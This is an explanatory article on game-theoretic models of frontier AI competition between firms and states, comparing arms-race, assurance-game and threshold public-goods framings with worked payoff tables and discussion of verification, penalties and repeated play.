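# Arms race, assurance game or shared threshold: three models of frontier AI competition

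## The three models and the game theory behind them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the states that back or direct them. They compete for markets and for military and political advantage. Many of them also believe that the systems they are working towards could cause a disaster, such as a loss of human control over AI, that would harm even those who caused it. Economists, philosophers and security analysts study this competition with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, racing means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible. Restraint means developing them more slowly than one could, either by pausing or by going no faster than safety work does. The prize is what the winner gains over the loser.

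Researchers who model the competition disagree about whether a disaster that would ruin every developer gives any of them a reason to hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. A player suffers the same loss whether it deploys first or waits for a rival to deploy, so the loss doesn't affect which choice is better, and a larger catastrophe deters no better than a smaller one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different result for two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. When the risk of a shared disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and at high risk, permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

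Three descriptions of the competition underlie this disagreement. In the arms race model, each developer is better off racing, whatever the others do, because racing wins the prize if the others hold back and avoids defeat if they race. The developers therefore all race, even though they might all prefer that everyone held back.

The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, assumes a greater danger from racing. A developer would rather hold back if the others do too, and it races only because it expects them to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this model to the United States and China. It argues that if superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it risks war and loss of control on such a scale that both states should prefer joint restraint.

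In a threshold public-goods game, a group avoids a shared danger if its members' combined restraint reaches a certain level, no matter who supplies it. One member's sacrifice is wasted if the others do too little.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A player is anyone whose choice affects the result. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, taking into account everything that matters to them, such as money, security and the chance of ruin. Payoffs therefore already include the fear of catastrophe. A dominant strategy is a choice that is better for a player than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

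An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second point with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Game theory identifies both stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

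For two players with two choices each, and the same payoffs on both sides, four numbers describe the whole game. Their customary names come from the literature on cooperation:

- R, the reward, goes to each player if both hold back.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who holds back alone.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who races alone.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player if both race.

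A player's best reply to a rival who holds back depends on whether T or R is larger, and its best reply to one who races depends on whether P or S is larger. If R is larger than P, both players are better off when both hold back than when both race.

### One race, several games

A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, makes it possible to move between games by changing one number. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The figures here are illustrative. Being first is worth 12 and being second is worth 4. At equal pace each country has an even chance, so each expects 8. A country that races alone wins three times out of four and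 expects 10, which leaves its rival with 6. If either country races, both also bear a shared cost, the expected damage from a disaster. With that cost at 1, the payoffs are these, country A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| A races | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. Racing is dominant, and in the only equilibrium both countries race and get 7 each, although both would get 8 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Trust would not help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still race to get 9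 instead of 8.

Now let the shared cost rise to 3:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival holds back, a developer now gets 7 from racing and 8 from restraint. If its rival races, racing is still better, yielding 5 rather than 3. The game has become an assurance game, in which R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, and it has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. A developer that says it would slow down if others did is claiming, in this notation, that R exceeds T.

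The two tables also show that Tan's argument applies when B will race regardless. In the column where B races, the shared cost of a disaster lowers both of A's payoffs by the same amount, so racing stays ahead by 2 however terrible the disaster. In the column where B holds back, A bears that cost only by racing. Tan assumes B will race because the model covers decisions made once a race is under way, while Abraham and colleagues model the choice before it starts. The algebra is correct in both, and the disagreement is over the factual question of whether a rival can still be brought to stop.

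Some people would reject both tables because they think the danger is small and the benefits of speed are large. For them the game is deadlock, in which both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint: T > P > R > S. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides an example, with these payoffs for each round of a race between a safe and an unsafe way of developing AI:

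| | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A develops safely | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A develops unsafely | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In each round, unsafe development is the dominant strategy, as racing is in the prisoner's dilemma. But each round is a deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so neither has any use for an agreement to slow down. Over the whole race, unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, joint safety is worth more, so the race as a whole can be a social dilemma.

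In the opposite case, harmony, holding back is dominant: R exceeds T, and S exceeds P. To get there from the assurance game above, suppose that the danger adds up, so that each racing country contributes a cost of 3 and two of them together impose 6 on everyone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

Only the bottom right cell has changed. A country facing a racing rival now gets 3 by accepting defeat and 2 by racing too, which doubles the danger. In AI, the range of conditions that produce harmony depends on whether a second racer increases the danger. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes in its main model that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster, and harmony then appears only if disaster is certain. The essay acknowledges that the range is much wider if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause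 the disaster.

In the remaining combination, T exceeds R and S exceeds P, so each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. This game is called chicken. Players in unequal positions can also face different incentives. Roussel and colleagues find a region, which they call Subversion, where the leading state prefers to pause and the trailing state prefers to race.

A verbal description of a rivalry rarely settles which of these games it is. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match entries from a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model matched the 604 entries that involved real strategic interaction to an average of three games each. The instructions were deliberately permissive, which raises the average, but the result is still a reason not to infer payoffs from a description of competition alone.

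### Two equilibria and doubt about the other player

In the assurance game, both countries prefer joint restraint, which gives each a payoff of 8, to joint racing, which gives each 5. Game theorists call the better equilibrium payoff-dominant. The countries may not reach it, because a country that holds back alone gets 3, while one that races always gets at least 5.

Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability p. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 8p + 3(1 − p), and racing gives 7p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3, so A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both moves as equally likely, should race. Joint racing is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when players are unsure of each other. In general, joint racing is risk-dominant when T + P exceeds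 R + S, and here the sums are 12 and 11.

The larger the disaster, the less confidence A needs to choose restraint. In this example, the required confidence is 2 divided by the shared cost, for any cost above 2. At a cost of 5 it is 40 percent, which makes restraint risk-dominant, and at a cost of 20 it is 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the critical probability falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, and conclude that inspection of a rival could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. The required confidence never falls to zero, because as long as P exceeds S, a country that is certain its rival is racing will race as well.

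Having more rivals also weakens the case for restraint when safety requires everyone to hold back. If a developer is 90 percent sure that each of ten rivals will hold back, and regards their decisions as independent, it can be only 35 percent sure that all ten will.

### Public goods and free-riding

Models with more than two players usually start from the public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Standard examples are clean air, national defence and the absence of a global disaster. Free-riding means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it.

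Suppose, as in the standard laboratory version, that five people have 10 units each and may put them into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all five. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 30, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But a contribution of 10 returns only 6 to the person who makes it, so someone who keeps their 10 while the other four contribute ends with 34. Keeping the units is the dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

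That conclusion depends on the benefit growing smoothly with each contribution. If the benefit arrives only when total contributions reach a set level, a contributor who brings the total to that level can gain far more than they give up, so free-riding is no longer the dominant strategy.

### Who the players are, and what they could agree on

Fudenberg and Koh model firms as the players, though they think the results might extend to the United States and China. Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. model states. The choice of players affects the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A state that values its own survival has more to lose. The same technology, with the same risk, could therefore put companies in a prisoner's dilemma and governments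 in an assurance game.

Real competition happens at both levels at once. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, then simplify by assuming that countries guide the choices of their companies. Roussel and colleagues concede that treating a nation as one rational actor leaves out the contests inside it. For example, a government facing an election may favour a policy that harms the country in the long term.

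Each model calls for a different kind of agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless something changes the payoffs. Tan proposes two such changes, legal liability for unsafe deployment and a rule that the winner share the prize. A government can impose such measures on firms by law, but they are much harder to arrange between great powers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

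In an assurance game, the payoffs do not need to change. Each side lacks good evidence about the other, so a useful agreement provides for verification, through inspections or monitoring that would reveal a breach early enough to respond. Penalties matter less, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no incentive to cheat. Members of a group facing a shared threshold must also agree on roughly where the dangerous line lies and how much restraint each owes, and a member who is confident that the others will do enough still has a reason to do less.

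## The arms race model

The case for racing towards advanced AI rests on four premises: being first is worth much more than being second, moving faster reduces safety, the rival will not wait, and nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down. The first two determine the payoffs. If the prize is large enough compared with the danger that speed adds, racing is the dominant strategy. The third premise then follows, because a rival with the same payoffs will race too. If the prize is smaller, the third premise is justified only by evidence about what a particular rival intends. The fourth rules out the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma, a contract with penalties.

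### The value of being first

Advocates of racing see the prize for states as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one country to dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country only months behind on AGI might never catch up (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). The usual reason given is that AI systems will do more and more AI research themselves, so a small lead will grow. For companies, the prize is a market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) explain in *AI Safety and Competition* why an early lead in that market could last: users supply data that improves the product, a company with better internal models builds the next ones faster, and customers are reluctant to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits.

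Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. An AI system that could overwhelm a country that has only today's technology might not overwhelm one whose systems are a single step behind. If so, the winner needs a long lead, which is hard to get. Returns to extra computing power and data diminish, so catching up takes fewer resources than pushing ahead, and a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. As of 2025, AI companies could not stop a well-equipped state from stealing their models. A state that expected to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the race ended. Even if AI began rapidly improving itself, the leader might not benefit, because humans would also be more likely to lose control of it.

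Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy or block nearly every warhead on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks.

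Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't call any of their points conclusive, and an advocate of racing has two good replies. First, the prize doesn't have to be decisive. A company can have ample reason to race for a few years of market leadership, and nuclear deterrence doesn't change that. Second, leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. The criticism therefore weakens the case for racing between states more than between firms, and only to the extent that governments accept it.

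### The cost of speed

If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Such tests are of little use if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work over the long term. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the developers who finish first may be those willing to abandon safety altogether.

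Competition can also improve safety, since customers do not want a product that fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in prevention, and that this spending is hard to distinguish from ordinary work on quality. However, it finds that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Since the argument over racing is about catastrophes, this exception largely preserves the arms race model's premise.

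A more serious objection is that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a slower race might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but reply that many of the necessary preparations are social, such as legislation and treaties, and that better AI cannot speed these up very much. However, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. Slower development prolongs the second danger, so it lowers the total risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

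### Whether the rival will wait

Writing in mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that states were not in an AGI race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights, the numbers a rival would need to run them. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. A state that starts racing because it assumes its rival will may therefore provoke a race that was not already under way.

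This evidence is more than a year old, and because it concerns governments, it reveals little about companies, which are plainly rivals. But companies can also have a reason to wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms with similar technology choose whether to deploy it now or test it first and deploy later. If one deploys, both learn whether the technology is safe. When private testing is precise and the first-mover advantage is large, both firms may deploy too early. When testing is imprecise, each would rather let the other deploy first, and fewer firms deploy at first than would maximise their joint profit. The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after the first period, so it is a poor guide to irreversible disasters.

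An advocate of racing can accept that rivals sometimes wait, but still object that a government cannot tell whether its rival is waiting or working in secret. On this view, the case for racing depends largely on whether an agreement could be checked and enforced.

### Whether anyone can enforce an agreement

Aschenbrenner thought arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because a state could break out of an agreement too easily. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI is harder to control than nuclear technology, which needs distinctive and visible facilities. Civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same equipment, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading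 states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, and deny those who refuse access to valuable markets. That could make rivals less suspicious of each other, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Deterrence is another substitute for a treaty. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors propose that each great power threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow the race for a time. But better algorithms will reduce the need for large data centres, the obvious targets, and if defences against hacking improve, the only remaining threat may be a missile strike. They favour negotiated agreements and cite the Cold War as evidence that hostile powers can make them, but they concede that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing one.

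The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong between great powers, though weak between companies that answer to the same government.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. It assumes that teams are rivals and that safety slows them down, and examines how dangerous the race then becomes. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when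 *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all of them have chosen safety *s*, and one considers cutting its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that event it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ set at 1, it comes to:

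| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

In the model, danger rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. It falls as μ grows, because capability then matters more in the race and skimping on safety gains a team less. If two teams with enmity 1 can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

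Teams cannot pause in this model, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Abraham and colleagues object that it leaves out the teams' incentives to invest in the race at all. The model's practical lesson is about enmity, which is easier to change than the technology. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner must donate half the prize, and the firms regard such donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk in the two-team case above drops from 50 to 20 percent. The promise would take effect only once every competitor had signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

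### When acceleration dominates

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how dangerous a race will be, while the game by Abraham and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, shows when two countries will race. With symbols in place of the earlier figures, the first country to reach AGI receives *A*, the second receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

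Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Acceleration is better when the second figure is larger, which simplifies to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the prize multiplied by the extra chance of winning that acceleration brings. If the rival accelerates, the shared cost cancels and acceleration is always better, so acceleration is dominant exactly when the inequality above holds. When *c* is larger than the left side, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

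The earlier illustration, with 12 for the winner, 4 for the loser and a one-in-four chance for the slower country, has its turning point at 0.25 × 8 = 2. That is why a cost of 1 produced a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 an assurance game. Other assumptions move the turning point:

| | *A* | *B* | *x* | Cost above which acceleration stops being dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
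| The loser gets nothing | 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| The slower country almost never wins | 12 | 4 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Acceleration gains little time | 12 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The loser soon catches up | 12 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With a cost of 1, the first three cases are prisoner's dilemmas and the last two are coordination games. Arguments about fast followers and stolen models concern *B*, the loser's payoff, and can change the type of game even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. Those estimates affect *c*, so a government that thinks disaster unlikely may see a prisoner's dilemma where another sees a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same payoffs, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

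The condition also helps in judging the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to argue against racing. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, joint restraint gives each side 3, joint racing gives each 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. They lower joint racing from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, which leaves racing dominant. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because they doubt that racing would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true of strict dominance. But racing still does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back, and better against one that races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Their own reasoning supports lowering the lone racer's payoff further, because a lone racer also builds dangerous AI, a risk the RAND game includes by subtracting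 *c* even when only one side accelerates. Counting this risk would bring the payoff below 3 and produce a coordination game.

### The number of competitors

Models with two countries keep the algebra simple, but several companies compete at the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level, above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris 2026).

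The critical size also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, firms with more resources can increase both safety and speed, so limiting resources could do harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. So could a credible commitment by one firm to go slowly, because its rivals would slow down too. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a rival's restraint gives a firm no reason to slow down.

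Gan models three companies during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating the programming side of AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. If the companies race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three adopted the same limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Adding more companies again makes each one race harder.

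Gan also asks whether the companies are driven more by the contest for the prize or by bearing only part of the danger they each create. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed from the model. It accounts for 44 percent if the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is lowered to 25 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the speed and the danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed pace. Some of the contest's importance therefore comes from that assumption.

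### Repetition, penalties and enforcement

If racing is dominant in a single encounter, players hold back only if something outside that encounter, such as the prospect of meeting again, gives them a reason to. When two players play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish betrayal in later rounds. This doesn't work if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so both will defect there, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the players don't know when the game will end and care enough about later rounds, cooperation can be an equilibrium.

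An AGI race has no fixed length, but it ends once someone wins. In the repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, each round passes without AGI with probability *p*, and the countries earn something from ordinary progress in those rounds. Suppose they earn 2 each if both hold back and 1 each if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3. With the original figures of 12, 4 and one in four, and a cost of 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Abraham and colleagues' condition for sustained restraint then reduces to *p* > 0.5. At *p* = 0.75, a country can expect 14 if both always hold back and 12 if it accelerates first. At *p* = 0.5, it can expect 10 either way.

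In this example, mutual restraint can last only if AGI is on average more than two rounds away. A round is the time a country needs to notice and respond to a breach, so slow detection has the same effect as a short race. Without the threat of retaliation, restraint would have to bring a higher payoff than accelerating while the race went on. If careful development brought 0.25 more per round than accelerating alone, for example because customers paid for reliability, restraint would be stable if *p* exceeded 0.8.

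Both results depend on AGI being some way off. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, but they note that the chance of reaching AGI may grow as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee a stage at which *p* will be too low to sustain restraint, they are in much the same position as players who know which round is the last, and the agreement may collapse well before that stage.

Repeating the game can also intensify competition, as it does in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding the option of a preemptive strike also intensifies the competition. The model yields conditions for cooperation only when it includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

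A penalty is more dependable, if someone can impose it. Suppose the RAND game included a fine that only a country that accelerates must pay. With the original figures and a cost of 1, a fine above 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and a fine above 2 would make restraint dominant. A larger disaster, which falls on both countries, could not make restraint dominant. Tan's proposed legal liability would be such a penalty.

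*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would arrange for AI companies to share computing power and data, and would charge a fee to cover the extra risk from their faster progress. The penalty for going around the broker would be losing access to later deals. This threat works while later deals are valuable, but it would do little to deter a company about to win a prize that made such deals unnecessary.

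The arms race model therefore predicts that a voluntary promise will not slow anyone down, and a recent agreement will test this. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan thinks the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but expects the companies to keep racing, because each still has as much to gain from speed as before.

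## The assurance game model

Two rivals who both want restraint can still end up racing if neither is sure the other will hold back. International relations scholars, who studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, call it the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so even states that only want to keep what they have may arm against each other.

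The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated this model with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at their post. Anyone who leaves can catch a rabbit, but it is a smaller meal, and the stag escapes. Every hunter's first choice is therefore to cooperate. A hunter may still leave, suspecting that someone else doesn't understand the plan, can't resist a passing rabbit, or has doubts about a third hunter. A hunter who voices this suspicion makes cooperation less likely, because the others then expect that hunter to leave.

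Governments also can't bind their successors, so a rival that sincerely wants restraint today may not want it in five years. And a state that trusts the wrong rival may lose much more than a hunter's meal. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead and respond to it, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean catastrophe. Much of the argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is about whether a state today could survive a rival's lead long enough to respond.

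### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions without defending them. They argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons.

One danger is war. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to neutralise its deterrent would have good reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the assumptions; if it could hide the project, which is unlikely given the project's size; or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves, which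 means that the United States might lose.

Another risk is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate its probability, but a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage would also require extremely rapid progress, and they expect control to be hardest when progress is that fast. Finally, a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it the means to take over their own country.

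If these dangers are large enough, the race is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint dominant, but their text describes the game above.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

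That figure is low partly because holding back alone is only one point worse than joint racing. This doesn't fit Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. The United States goes ahead because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back, and it is 80 percent confident.

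A decisive advantage therefore makes both racing and trusting a rival more dangerous. The example leaves out the risks of war and a takeover at home. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, modest confidence is enough only if those risks are substantial.

### How likely a disaster must be

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the comparison in symbols. It responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argues that mutual deterrence can't work for AI because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, whereas a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. A country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

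The essay's model has two sides, and each decides whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes, and both get 0. If one builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which is a disaster worth −*D* to both sides. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. One side's expected payoffs are:

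| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| Race | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

Against a rival that holds back, restraint is better if (1 − *q*)*W* is less than *qD*, which simplifies to

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Racing is the better response to a rival that races unless disaster is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below the critical value and an assurance game when *q* is above it. The game by Abraham and colleagues also changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as its shared cost rises. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (*W* = 1, *D* = 9), the critical value is 10 percent. Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only if *D* equals *W*.

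A side that is sure its rival will hold back does the same, because building would expose it to a danger it could otherwise avoid. This result does not depend on retaliation.

### How sure each side must be

The condition on *q* establishes only that joint restraint is an equilibrium. A side that doubts its rival needs a second condition, which follows from the same payoffs. Racing always improves its prospects in the contest by (1 − *q*)*W*. If the rival holds back, racing turns a draw into a win, and if the rival races, it turns a defeat into an even contest. Racing adds to the danger only if the rival holds back, since otherwise the danger exists anyway. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected extra harm is *pqD*. Restraint is the better choice when this is at least as large as the gain:

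*p* ≥ (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*).

With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, a side that puts *q* at 12 percent must be about 81 percent sure of its rival. At 20 percent, it need be only 44 percent sure. Restraint becomes the safer choice for a side that thinks its rival equally likely to race or hold back once *q* passes about 18 percent. Other values of *D* give quite different results:

| *D*, if *W* is 1 | *q* above which joint restraint is an equilibrium | *q* above which restraint is better at even odds | Confidence needed if *q* is 20% |
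|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | Certainty is not enough |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | Certainty is not enough |
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The essay concludes from the risk estimates of people who run the leading AI companies that cooperation with China is possible in game-theoretic terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". These estimates support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. If *D* is 9, someone who puts *q* at exactly 10 percent would have to be certain that the rival will cooperate, and "not zero" is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma.

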